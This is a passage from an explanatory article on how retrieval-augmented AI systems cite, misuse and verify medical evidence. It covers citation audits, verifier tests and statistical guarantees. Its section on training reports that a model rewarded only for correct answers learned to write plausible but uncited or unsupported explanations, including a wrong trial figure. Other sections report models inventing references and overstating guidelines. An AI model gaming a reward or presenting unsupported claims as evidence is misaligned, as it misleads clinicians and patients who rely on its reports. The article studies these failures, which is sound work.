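$$P(y \mid q, D') = \prod_t P(y_t \mid q, D', y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The passages appear only as something for each prediction to take into account. At each step, the model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *zᵢ* and converts the scores into probabilities:

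$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Retrieved passages change the scores, but they can't make any token impossible, because *e* raised to any score is greater than zero. Suppose the model is choosing between only two doses and, without a passage, both have a score of 2, so each has a probability of 50%. If a drug label in the input raises the score of the correct dose to 5, its probability rises to about 95%. Software that picks tokens in proportion to their probability would still choose the wrong dose about once in 21 answers. Always taking the most likely token avoids these random errors, but if a wrong token still has the highest score with the passages in the input, the system will give the wrong answer every time.

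Small error rates add up over a long answer, as they do over the steps of a pipeline. In the Yale evaluation, 97.1% of the statements for which GPT-4o cited a relevant passage were true. If errors were independent, an answer of 20 such statements would be entirely true only about 55% of the time, and somewhat more often if errors cluster in the harder questions.

A model may also fail to use a relevant passage that it receives. When the search had found support for a must-have statement but GPT-4o didn't cite that support, its answers covered 60.6% of such statements, compared with 65.3% when it had no passages. The other passages seem to have distracted it from the useful one.

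A model may also read a passage correctly but apply it to the wrong case. Without retrieval, GPT-4o judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal. With retrieval, it called the level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that did not apply to the question. When asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time, it answered 400 mg, a dose that several retrieved studies had used for other purposes. Both models took "How long does this year's flu usually last?" as a question about the illness when they answered without retrieval, but gave the length of the flu season once they had passages to read. Outdated or contradictory papers can also mislead a model.

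Models also add material that was not in the retrieved passages. With retrieval switched on, 37.8% of the references Llama gave were not among the passages it had received, and the researchers could not find 77% of those references anywhere online. For GPT-4o, the shares were 10.2% and 13.3%. The instruction to answer from the passages is also only text in the input, and it affects the output in the same way as the passages.

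Developers could prevent a system from inventing statements by having software print only sentences copied from the documents, but the system then could not combine a drug label with a patient's record. A copied sentence can still come from the wrong paragraph, such as the one in the apixaban label that gives the dose after hip replacement.

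## Do the cited passages support the claims?

A clinician who opens a citation needs the passage to support the claim beside it. Audits published since 2024 have found that cited passages often support only part of the claim, and sometimes none of it, even when the source is real and on the right subject. The check of OpenEvidence's references covered only whether the sources exist, which is an easier test to pass. Measured rates of support depend on how a system attaches its citations and how strictly the auditors define support.

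### Ways of attaching a citation

A developer can ask a model to give references using only what it learned in training. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three models. Llama-3-8B and UltraMedical, a model with extra medical training, gave references that were wrong, invented or badly formatted. GPT-4o formatted its references correctly, but they all dated from before 2018.

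In the basic RAG design, the model cites the retrieved passages while it writes. This needs no further search, but the model can cite only what the search found for the question as a whole. If a search about apixaban returned only the dosing section of the label, the model would have no passage to support the claim that patients can take the drug with or without food, but might cite the dosing section anyway.

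A system can instead search after the model has written the answer, running a new search for each sentence and attaching the passages that match it best. For the sentence about food, it would now retrieve the section of the label on food. But the search looks for passages that agree with the sentence, so for a false sentence it may find an outdated or weak paper that makes the same claim. The citation also cannot show where the claim came from, because the model did not have the passage when it wrote the sentence.

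MedCite, built by Xiao Wang's team, combines the two methods. The model receives retrieved documents and cites them as it writes. The system then searches PubMed again for each sentence, has a language model choose among the results, and merges the new citations with the old ones. This second search narrows the candidates by keyword before ranking them by similarity of meaning, because similarity alone can match documents too loosely for citation. For a sentence about chlorotoxin, a similarity search returned a document about a different toxin, calitoxin, which doesn't help readers check the claim.

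All these methods can leave the reader with a whole article or guideline section to search. Some systems therefore give a verbatim quote with each claim. Ordinary code can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, and the reader can compare claim and quote without opening another document. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes a system that restricts the model further by extracting relevant sentences from a patient's notes and inserting them word for word into a template the model drafted for the question.

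### Citation precision and recall

Researchers usually score citations with two measures. Citation recall is the share of claims that have full support from their citations, taking all the citations for a claim together. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support their claim. MedCite's version of precision accepts a citation that supports only part of the claim:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{claims with full support}}{\text{all claims}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{citations with full or partial support}}{\text{all citations}}$$

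Suppose an answer about the fictional apixaban patient makes four claims and gives five citations.

| Claim | Citation | What the citation supports |
|---|---|---|
| The usual dose is 5 mg twice daily | Label, section 2.1 | The whole claim |
| Patients who meet two of the three criteria take 2.5 mg twice daily | Label, section 2.1 | The whole claim |
| Patients can take apixaban with or without food | Label, section 2.1 | Nothing |
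| The patient is 82 and weighs 58 kg | Date of birth in the record | The age |
| | Recent clinic note | The weight |

Three of the four claims have full support, so recall is 75%. Four of the five citations support at least part of their claim, so precision is 80%. If an auditor required every citation to establish its whole claim alone, precision for the same answer would drop to 40%. Adding a fifth claim with no citation would lower recall to 60% but leave precision at 80%, so a model can achieve high precision by citing only the claims that are easy to support.

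### Audits of cited answers

One of the first large audits came from Stanford. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a system that writes medical questions, collects models' answers with their sources, and uses a language model to judge whether the sources support the statements. (Kevin Wu, the lead author, is not the Wu behind the NOHARM benchmark.) According to the 2024 preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, the team automated the check because medical experts' time is expensive and new models appear quickly.

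According to the summary in *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), half or more of the responses lacked full support. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, notes that even retrieval-augmented models gave valid links without fully supported answers. Scoring whole responses is strict, because a single unsupported statement can fail a long answer. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is a poor guide to what current models do.

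MedCite's evaluation shows how much the method of citing matters. These are its results on yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, which VerifAI's developers also used:

| Model | When it cites | Correct yes or no | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | While writing | 92.6% | 53.9% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | Afterwards | 87.7% | 79.6% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | Both (MedCite) | 92.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |
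| Llama-3-8B | While writing | 85.0% | 35.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Afterwards | 72.1% | 64.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Both (MedCite) | 85.0% | 74.9% | 69.5% |

Citing while writing, as the basic RAG design does, gave the worst citations for both models. Nearly half of GPT-4o's statements lacked full support. A second search for each statement fixed many of these citations, and MedCite's answers were as accurate as before because it still writes from retrieved documents. The models that added citations only after answering were less accurate because they had answered without documents.

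Citation scores can rise while the answers get worse. In a separate comparison, Xiao Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer with and without retrieved documents, and attached citations afterwards in both cases. Without documents, it got 71% of the questions right and had a citation recall of 59%. With documents, accuracy rose to 83% but recall fell to 49%. The researchers point out that a search can find support for a statement even if it is irrelevant to the question or part of a hallucinated answer. A buyer comparing two products on citation scores alone could choose the one that is wrong more often.

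*VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026), which is distinct from the general-domain system VeriCite, reports much lower support. Four models answered 500 BioASQ questions from PubMed abstracts, citing the abstracts as they wrote. The team paired each sentence with each abstract cited for it, then used a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another to label the pairs. When the models received three or five abstracts, the sentence was judged to follow from the abstract in only 27–41% of pairs. The rate fell further as the number of abstracts rose towards 15.

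Part of the gap between this range and MedCite's 57% for GPT-4o may come from MedCite's acceptance of partial support. The studies also used different models and judges. VERICITE's most useful result, which doesn't depend on the exact level of support, is that replacing the search results with abstracts chosen by experts improved the answers but hardly improved the citations. Better searching therefore won't fix citations by itself, because the model still attaches good abstracts to the wrong sentences or writes claims they don't fully support.

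*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* tests how models judge the risk of bias in research, meaning the risk that a study's methods distorted its results. The documents explicitly supported roughly 60–65% of the judgements from models including GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5. GPT-5 had the highest rate, 64.3%, and GPT-3.5, which is years older, was only modestly worse. Many judgements that agreed with the human assessors' still had no explicit support. Because the task is different, these rates are limited evidence about citations in answers to clinicians.

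Faulty references also seem to cluster in wrong answers. *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, a study of GPT-5 on orthopaedic exam questions, checked the references in all 44 wrong answers and in 44 of the 159 correct ones. It found fabricated or misrepresented references in half of the wrong answers and in 16% of the correct answers it checked. If those correct answers were typical, about 23% of all 203 answers had a faulty reference. A physician who finds one bad citation therefore has reason to distrust the answer, although half of the wrong answers had no faulty references.

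### From a claim to a quote that establishes it

Zhang and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University, checked each claim at every stage where its support could fail. They gave 14 models 222 questions about four American guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of cardiovascular disease. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions from each of 74 guideline subsections: a request for a fact, a short patient case, and a question about how to discuss the topic with a patient.

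Every model received the same guideline sections for a given question. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had chosen them from one-line summaries, and its choices included the right section for about 92% of the questions. The answering model had to write two or three short sentences and follow each claim with a marker containing the section's identifier and a short verbatim quote. If the sections didn't contain the answer, it had to say so.

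The researchers treated each sentence with a checkable clinical statement as one claim. A citation counted only for the nearest claim before it. Code then checked that the quoted words were in the cited section, ignoring small differences such as capitalization and allowing an ellipsis in the middle. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether the quotes supported the whole claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicted it. The model was given the question, the claim and the quotes, but not the rest of the guideline.

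Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims, of which 645 (98.0%) had a genuine quote. The quotes supported at least part of the claim in 643 cases (97.7%), but the whole claim in only 244 (37.1%).

Most of the missing evidence was available. In 345 of the partly supported claims, the only fault was a detail that the quotes didn't mention. DeepSeek V4 Flash searched the sections that Opus had received and found fresh quotes establishing 316 of these claims in full. That brings the total to

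$$\frac{244 + 316}{658} = 85.1\%.$$

Most of what Opus had written was in the guidelines, but it hadn't shown the reader where. The table compares Opus with six of the other models. The last column shows the result of a later test with a different instruction about quotes.

| Model | Claims | Claims with a genuine quote | Full support from the model's own quotes | Full support after adding quotes | Full support with the new instruction |
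|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 568 | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 570 | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% | 8.3% |

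GPT-5.4's quotes fully supported twice as large a share of its claims as Opus's did, but the gap shrank to less than eight points after the search for fresh quotes. The two models differ more in how completely they quote the guidelines than in how closely they follow them. The difference still matters to clinicians, who would need to check the guideline again for most of Opus's claims.

The two small models at the bottom of the table failed at an earlier step. Almost a third of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotes did not match the cited section. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, where they counted only for the last claim. If each citation could cover up to five preceding claims, the share of claims with a genuine quote would rise from 36.3% to 63.2%, but readers would have to work out which quote belongs to which claim.

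### What partial support leaves out

In one answer, Opus wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks of pregnancy, to lower her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quote recommends counselling about that dose for that purpose but does not mention when to start. In another case, GLM-5.2 gave doses for two high-intensity statins and wrote that they can lower LDL cholesterol by at least 50%. Its quote names both drugs as preferred for patients at high risk but does not include the doses or the percentage. A doctor would probably already know that these statins are an option, so the quote should have confirmed the doses.

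Zhang and colleagues call this fault an unsupported addition, and it accounts for 347 of the 401 Opus claims that their quotes did not fully support. The other 54 overstate what the quote says. Opus made a recommendation or finding stronger or more certain in 40 of these, for instance by changing "may consider" to "should". It extended a statement about one group of patients to a wider group in nine, and presented an association as a cause in five. Overstatements are rarer than unsupported additions but arguably more serious, because a longer quote would not fix them. The judge found no contradictions between Opus's claims and their quotes.

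Longer claims contain more details that the cited passages must support. Over half of Opus's quoted claims had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's.

| Length of claim | Claude Opus 5, full support | GPT-5.4, full support |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 59.3% | 81.0% |
| 25 to 34 words | 42.6% | 76.4% |
| 35 words or more | 28.1% | 72.1% |
| All claims with a genuine quote | 37.8% | 76.9% |

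If Opus had kept its own support rate in each row but written the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4, its overall rate would have been about 44.5%. Length therefore explains roughly seven points of the 39-point gap between the two models.

The wording of the prompt also affects the results. The original prompt asked for a "SHORT" quote, which may have encouraged models to leave out details. When the team asked for a quote that supports every point of the claim, the quotes became about a quarter longer and full support rose to 54.0% for Opus and 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Results also vary between runs, and Opus scored 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2% in three runs with the original prompt. The much-quoted 37.1% is therefore its lowest result. A developer could improve on it by changing one line of the prompt, but Opus stayed far behind GPT-5.4 under every condition.

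These figures come from favourable conditions, which Zhang and colleagues describe as close to a best case. GPT-4o-mini wrote each question from a particular subsection, so the guidelines contained an answer, and the models nearly always received it. Real questions are often vaguer, and some have no answer in the guidelines. Two clinical professionals reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions and found nearly all of them acceptable, which shows that the questions were reasonable but not that they resemble what clinicians ask.

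Using a model as the judge adds a different uncertainty. DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the sections, picked out the claims, judged whether they were supported and searched for the missing quotes, and it was also one of the 14 models under test. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts and agreed with it in about 90% of them. A stricter judge, Grok 4.3, found full support for only 29.6% of Opus's quoted claims and 64.1% of GPT-5.4's. The gap between the models was large with either judge, but the exact percentages depended on which judge was used.

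### Training that rewards the answer alone

A model can learn to produce citations that look right without learning to support its claims. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) showed this in *MedAgent-R1* by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in two ways. They taught it to search guidelines, drug labels, a medical database and PubMed, summarise the evidence with citations, and then answer. The training examples had already passed an automatic check for support.

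At this point, the model correctly answered 69.6% of the questions on four medical benchmarks. In its evidence summaries, 16.5% of the claims either had no citation or cited text that didn't support them. Chen and colleagues call this the "fabrication rate", although it can include claims that cite real documents.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at each question, software scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. One version scored the final answer regardless of what the evidence summary contained, so the model could score as well by recalling an answer and writing a plausible explanation for it as by finding the evidence. Accuracy rose to 74.6%, but the share of uncited or unsupported claims almost doubled, to 31.8%. Search-R1, a model that other researchers had trained with a similar reward on general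 questions, had a share of 25.2% on the same test.

In a case about a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and a previous heart attack, the model trained only on answers correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin and properly cited the one guideline it had retrieved. It then added, without a citation, that drugs of empagliflozin's class had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. In that trial, cardiovascular deaths fell by 38% and major events by 14%. A doctor who relied on the explanation would greatly overestimate how much the drug reduces major events.

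The other version could earn credit for a correct answer only if every claim in its summary had support. A separate small model estimated the probability that the cited text establishes each claim, with zero for a claim that has no citation. If every claim scored above 0.7, the support score *F* was the average. If even one claim fell short, *F* was −0.5. Apart from two smaller terms that encouraged relevant searches and discouraged unnecessary ones, the reward was

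$$R = A\,[F > 0] + 0.5\,F,$$

where *A* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the bracket is 1 when *F* is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a correct answer comes with three claims that score 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Then *F* is 0.9 and the reward is 1.45. If the last claim scores 0.2 instead, the answer earns no credit for being correct and the reward is −0.25. A *wrong* answer with the three well-supported claims would earn 0.45, so the model does better to be wrong with good evidence than right with an unsupported explanation.

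This version reduced the share of uncited or unsupported claims to 4.7%, and its accuracy was 75.1%, slightly above that of the version trained only on answers. GPT-4o, using the same search tools, answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, but 8.8% of its claims were uncited or unsupported. When Chen and colleagues removed the all-or-nothing condition, keeping the support score but letting correct answers earn credit regardless, the share was 12.8%. Doubling the weight on support made the model hedge more and lowered its accuracy to 74.1%.

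In the empagliflozin case, the model trained to support its claims searched three times, found the trial report and correctly described the 38% as a reduction in cardiovascular deaths. It also seems to have relied more on retrieved text than the version trained only on answers. When the researchers replaced that text with text about other questions, its accuracy fell by 17 points, compared with five for the other version.

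The same pattern appeared in a model with 14 billion parameters, where the rate rose from 15.2% to 30.5% with a reward for answers alone and fell to 4.3% with the reward for support. Chen and colleagues did not test larger models, and big commercial models go through many other kinds of training, so the effect may not be the same size in them.

GPT-5.5 judged whether the citations supported the claims, and two physicians checked 300 of its verdicts. They confirmed the large difference between the two versions. Most of their disagreements with GPT-5.5 concerned claims that needed one small step of medical inference. For example, one source advised against empagliflozin when eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 30, and the model concluded that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no dose adjustment. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences as supported, while GPT-5.5 accepted 68%.

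## Can software check the claims reliably?

Few clinicians have time to open every citation, so developers often use a verifier, usually another model, to judge whether the sources support each claim. Verifiers agree well with clinicians about supported claims, which are the large majority in most texts, but they are much less reliable at finding errors. In one recent test, GPT-5.4 refuted only about a quarter of the sentences that clinicians considered wrong.

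### From an answer to a verdict

A verifier starts by splitting the answer into claims. "The patient is 82 and weighs 58 kg" becomes two claims, because the record might confirm the age and contradict the weight. The splitting is usually done by a language model, which can make mistakes. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 split a hospital summary that listed several tests and the conditions they had ruled out. One of the resulting claims was that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eye, which makes no sense. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) found large differences between models at this step. Gemini extracted relevant and correct facts from clinical notes, while Llama-3 extracted fewer and less consistent ones.

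The software then looks for evidence on each claim. It can use the passages the answer cites, which tests the citations but ignores any evidence the answer left out. Or it can run a new search of the literature or the patient's record, which may turn up a document that contradicts the claim.

Next, a judge compares the claim with the evidence and labels it as supported, refuted or undecided. Some systems divide the undecided claims into those with no evidence and those with conflicting evidence.

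The designer decides what the system does when a claim fails the check. It can have the model revise the claim, for example by changing "should" back to the guideline's "may consider", flag it for the reader, as VerifAI does with colours, or withhold it. Revision saves the reader the most work, but if the verdict is wrong, it can replace a correct statement with a worse one, and the reader never sees the original.

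### Two kinds of judge

One kind of judge is an entailment classifier, a fairly small model that takes a passage and a claim as input and outputs a probability for each of a few fixed labels. Its developers train it on pairs of texts that people have labelled. VERICITE used such a model to check citations. These classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but their output includes no explanation.

The other kind is a general language model prompted with the claim, the evidence and definitions of the labels. It costs more to run, but it can read dozens of passages at once, combine them and write an explanation of its verdict.

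Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, tested both kinds on 1,752 health claims from five public collections. The correct label for each claim was "supported", "contradicted" or "unaddressed". They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, which gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. Random labels would score about 0.32.

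| What the judge received | Classifiers, average | Language models, average |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.547 | 0.331 |
| The claim and PubMed abstracts from a search | 0.386 | 0.343 |
| The claim and its reference evidence | 0.692 | 0.648 |

The classifiers did surprisingly well even when given no evidence. They had trained on other claims from the same collections and had presumably learned what false claims there tend to look like. Such patterns are a poor basis for checking a language model, whose false statements read much like its true ones.

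Both kinds of judge did much better when given the reference evidence, but the search rarely found it. For claims whose source PubMed article was known, the first ten results included that article only 22% of the time. More than half of the claims came from a public health collection, and research abstracts on the subject of such claims often don't settle them. Retrieval helped with claims taken from research papers but often distracted the models on the others. Deka and Singh therefore recommend searching selectively instead of for every claim.

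### Checking a summary against the patient's record

A claim about a patient is easier to check than one about medicine in general, because most of the evidence should be in a single record. VeriFact, which Chung and colleagues built at Stanford, checks the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during a hospital stay. It splits both the summary and the record into short statements. For each summary statement, it retrieves up to 50 statements from the record, with the date and type of the note each came from. Llama 3.1 70B then labels the summary statement "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed".

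One summary stated that a patient "was intubated due to worsening septic shock". VeriFact labelled this "Not Supported" because, according to the nursing notes, the patient was intubated for a procedure. The patient did have septic shock, so a hurried reader could easily have accepted the sentence.

The team tested the system on the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care data from a Boston hospital. Each patient had two summaries, one written by Llama 3.1 and one by the patient's own clinicians. The researchers split each summary twice, once into sentences and once into smaller claims, for a total of 13,290 statements. (A later release of the data, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, has 13,070.) Three clinicians labelled every statement, and the majority label became the reference. Where all three disagreed, other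 physicians decided the label.

The labelling took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. At that pace, a clinician would need more than an hour to check the 28 claims in a typical model-written summary.

| Text | Agreement between two clinicians | VeriFact's best agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, smaller claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Model-written, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
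| Clinician-written, smaller claims | 73.3% | 64.9% |
| Clinician-written, sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% |

The preprint suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician's ability to check facts, but its two columns measure different things. The clinicians' figures show how often two individuals agreed. VeriFact's show how often it matched the reference, from which the majority vote had already removed many individual mistakes. Suppose there were only two labels and each clinician independently chose the right one with probability *p*. Two clinicians would then agree with probability

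$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

An agreement of 88.5% corresponds to a *p* of about 94%, which is higher than VeriFact's 88.8% on the same claims. For sentences, *p* is about 92%, almost the same as VeriFact's result. On this rough estimate, VeriFact is about as accurate as a clinician on sentences and somewhat less accurate on smaller claims, which is still impressive for an automatic check. However, its figures are the best of 72 combinations of settings, chosen on the same data.

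Agreement was far lower, at 31–34%, on statements that at least one clinician had labelled "Not Supported". When one of three people dissents, one pair out of three agrees, so figures near 33% suggest that all three rarely spotted the same error. Such uncertain reference labels limit how precisely anyone can measure a verifier's ability to find errors.

VeriFact's agreement rose substantially when it retrieved more of the record. With the settings that worked best for smaller claims, agreement went from 70.9% with five facts to 88.8% with 50, and it had not levelled off. Many of the "Not Supported" verdicts in the smaller searches were therefore probably wrong, because the supporting evidence was elsewhere in the record. Restricting the search to the current hospital stay also lowered agreement.

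The clinicians' own summaries were harder to check because the clinicians knew things that weren't in the available notes. VeriFact's agreement on the smaller claims in these summaries rises to 79.2% if the two negative labels count as one. Chung and colleagues expect performance to fall in the same way when a clinician edits a model's draft and adds something from a conversation with the patient.

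VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true, including old mistakes copied from note to note. In the apixaban example, it could find support for a weight of 71 kg in the 2023 note. If it also retrieved the newer note, the judge would have to choose 58 kg because that note is more recent, but the team found signs that the judge made little use of dates.

### How many flags are right

When errors are rare, a verifier can have high agreement and still detect them poorly. In an invented example, a verifier checks 200 claims, of which 10 are unsupported. Its sensitivity, the share of unsupported claims it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of supported claims it leaves alone, is 90%.

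| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Supported claims | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

Only 8 of the verifier's 27 flags are correct, and it misses 2 errors. Its verdict is correct on 179 of the 200 claims, or 89.5%. A program that marked every claim as supported would be correct on 95% and find no errors, so a verifier's overall agreement with experts is of little use without its sensitivity and specificity.

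The flags can still save work. A reader who checks only the flagged claims reads 27 instead of 200, and 1.2% of the unflagged claims are unsupported, compared with 5% of all claims. The share of correct flags depends on how common errors are. If 60 of the 200 claims were unsupported, as might happen with a model that quotes its sources incompletely, the same verifier would raise 62 flags, 48 of them correct.

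### Errors that look supported

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, tested verifiers on long answers to questions about mental health and pregnancy. Clinicians had marked 225 sentences in these answers as factually wrong. Five clinicians reviewed those sentences again, kept 86 as errors and dropped the other 139, often because the problem was an omission or deserved only a comment.

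The system split each sentence into claims, retrieved ten passages per claim from a collection of 30.3 million, and had a language model label the claim. A sentence counted as flagged if at least one of its claims was. The best search method with GPT-5.4 as the judge gave these results on the 225 sentences:

| Verdicts that count as a flag | Share of the 86 errors flagged | Share of flags that were right |
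|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 25.6% | 56.4% |
| Refuted or no evidence | 41.9% | 46.8% |
| Anything except supported | 55.8% | 47.1% |

Even with the broadest definition of a flag, the system missed 38 of the 86 errors, apparently because it labelled every claim in those sentences as supported. The flags look fairly accurate only because errors made up 38% of this sample. In the full collection, clinicians marked about 2% of sentences as wrong, and the reported scores imply that only about 6% of the "refuted" flags and 3% of the broader ones were right. Those figures rest on the original labels, many of which were overturned in the second review, but they show how much harder the task is at a realistic error rate.

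GPT-5.4 usually read the passages correctly. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, reviewed GPT-5.4's written reasoning and found all six steps sound for 89% of claims. The passages were less useful. Of those from the best search method, 56.5% were about the exact subject of the claim, but only 27% matched the patients or circumstances it referred to, and 42% affirmed or contradicted it. Only 14.5% met all three of these standards, came from a trustworthy source, and were complete excerpts.

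Huang and colleagues give the example of a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours. A relevant passage might give the dose as 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight. For a 60 kg adult, that is 300–600 mg, which fits the claim. But to reach that conclusion, the judge has to assume a weight and decide the passage applies to adults.

More reasoning, web search and medical training did not help much. GPT-5.4 found the same share of errors when it used eight times as many reasoning tokens. Searching Google instead of the fixed collection lowered the share to between 15% and 17%. MedGemma, a model with medical training, found only 16.3% of errors, twice as many as the similar Gemma 3. The older Mistral Small 3 found the most, 34.9%, but its reasoning was sound for only 64% of claims, so the researchers attributed much of its success to luck.

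The same system found 81.4% of the contradicted claims in SciFact, a benchmark of claims based on scientific papers. The collection contained about 90% of that benchmark's source articles, so it usually included a passage that supported or contradicted the claim. Like VerifAI's verifier, the system did well on prepared claims but worse on other text, so buyers should ask for results on the kind of text their own system produces.

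Huang and colleagues describe the failures as a fundamental limitation of retrieving evidence and then judging it, which is a strong conclusion to draw from 86 sentences in two specialties. Sampling uncertainty alone gives the 25.6% a range of about 17% to 36%. The reviewing clinicians had also seen the verdicts of six verifiers, which may have influenced which errors they kept. But the failure persisted across six models and four search methods, so replacing one component is unlikely to fix it.

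### Invented details in radiology summaries

Some developers ask a model whether a whole text contains anything invented, without splitting it first. Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, tried this with 180 summaries of Russian-language records from 30 patients who had had abdominal CT scans. Eighteen radiologists rated the summaries in groups of three, and six medium-sized, openly available models also rated them.

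The researchers compared the ratings by Kendall's coefficient of concordance, *W*, which is 1 for perfect agreement. On whether a summary was relevant, the best model reached 0.76. On whether it contained a hallucination, meaning information that was not in the record or that misrepresented it, the models scored between 0.37 and 0.55. For two sets of ratings,

$$W = \frac{1+\rho}{2},$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between their rankings. A *W* of 0.5 therefore means no correlation, so the models' verdicts on hallucinations had little or no relation to the radiologists'. The exact values are hard to interpret, because yes-or-no ratings produce many ties and *W* depends on how the calculation treats them.

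The individual mistakes are easier to assess. One summary correctly described a patient as a heavy smoker but added that he abused alcohol, which was not in the record, and the judge reported no error. In another case, the judge marked a chest X-ray of 4 April 2025 as nonexistent, although it was in the record. The judges had particular trouble with numbers and dates. Borisov and colleagues advise against using such models to search for hallucinations. Their result applies to compressed models of 20 to 33 billion parameters reading thousands of words at once, and it doesn't rule out that a stronger model checking one claim at a time could work.

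### When the evidence falls short

A system can abstain when a verifier finds too little evidence. *MedTrust-RAG* (Ning, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves 32 documents and has a verifier model try to write an explanation in which every statement cites one of them. If the documents are insufficient, the verifier must output a statement that they do not support a medically reliable answer, along with a description of what is missing. The system adds this description to the query and searches again. Once the verifier produces a valid explanation, another model uses it to write the answer.

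The verifier has to learn when to refuse. Its training set of more than 17,000 examples included two kinds of behaviour to avoid: explanations that the documents didn't support, and refusals when the documents contained enough evidence. If training penalised only unsupported answers, the model could avoid the penalty by refusing everything.

But the refusal isn't final, because the system answers from the model's parametric knowledge after three unsuccessful rounds. The questions with the least evidence therefore get unsupported answers. This approach suits the study's multiple-choice benchmarks, which reward guessing. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 2.7 percentage points higher than with the strongest ordinary RAG system, and with Qwen3-8B it was 2.4 points higher. Showing the refusal would serve a clinician better, even if the system then offered an answer marked as unsupported.

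### A guarantee that costs some claims

A rule for refusing does not show how often the remaining claims are right. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can provide that figure. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) apply it to language models in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. A verifier gives each claim a confidence score, and the system keeps only the claims that score above a threshold *τ*.

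To set the threshold, developers collect answers to *n* calibration questions and have experts label each claim as true or false. For answer *i*, let *rᵢ* be the highest score of any false claim, or zero if there are none. A threshold of at least *rᵢ* would have removed all the false claims from that answer. If the developers will accept a false claim in a share *α* of answers, they sort the *n* values and set *τ* to the *k*-th smallest, where

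$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Then

$$P(\text{every remaining claim in a new answer is true}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With 99 calibration questions and an *α* of 10%, *k* is 90. If the new question is like the others, the score of the highest-scoring false claim in its answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. This score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th value, and if it is, the system deletes the claim.

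This reasoning assumes that new questions come from the same pool as the calibration set. A threshold set on cardiology questions has no guarantee in paediatrics, and a new guideline or a different model can invalidate it. The guarantee is also an average over all questions. If 90% of questions concern common drugs and 95% of those answers contain no false claims, the rate for the remaining questions, on rare drugs, could be as low as 45% and the overall rate would still be 90%. The result also depends on the experts' labels, which can be inconsistent, as the clinicians' disagreements in the VeriFact study show.

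The method still works with a poor verifier, but it deletes many true claims. Suppose *τ* is 0.90 and the five claims in an answer, all true, score 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.70. The method deletes the last three. If the developers accept a false claim in only 1% of answers, *k* rises to 99 and *τ* becomes the highest value in the calibration set. A single false claim in that set with a score of 0.99 would then remove almost everything from every answer. An empty answer satisfies the guarantee because it contains no false claims, so the guaranteed percentage means little without the share of true claims that survive.

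### What checking claim by claim cannot find

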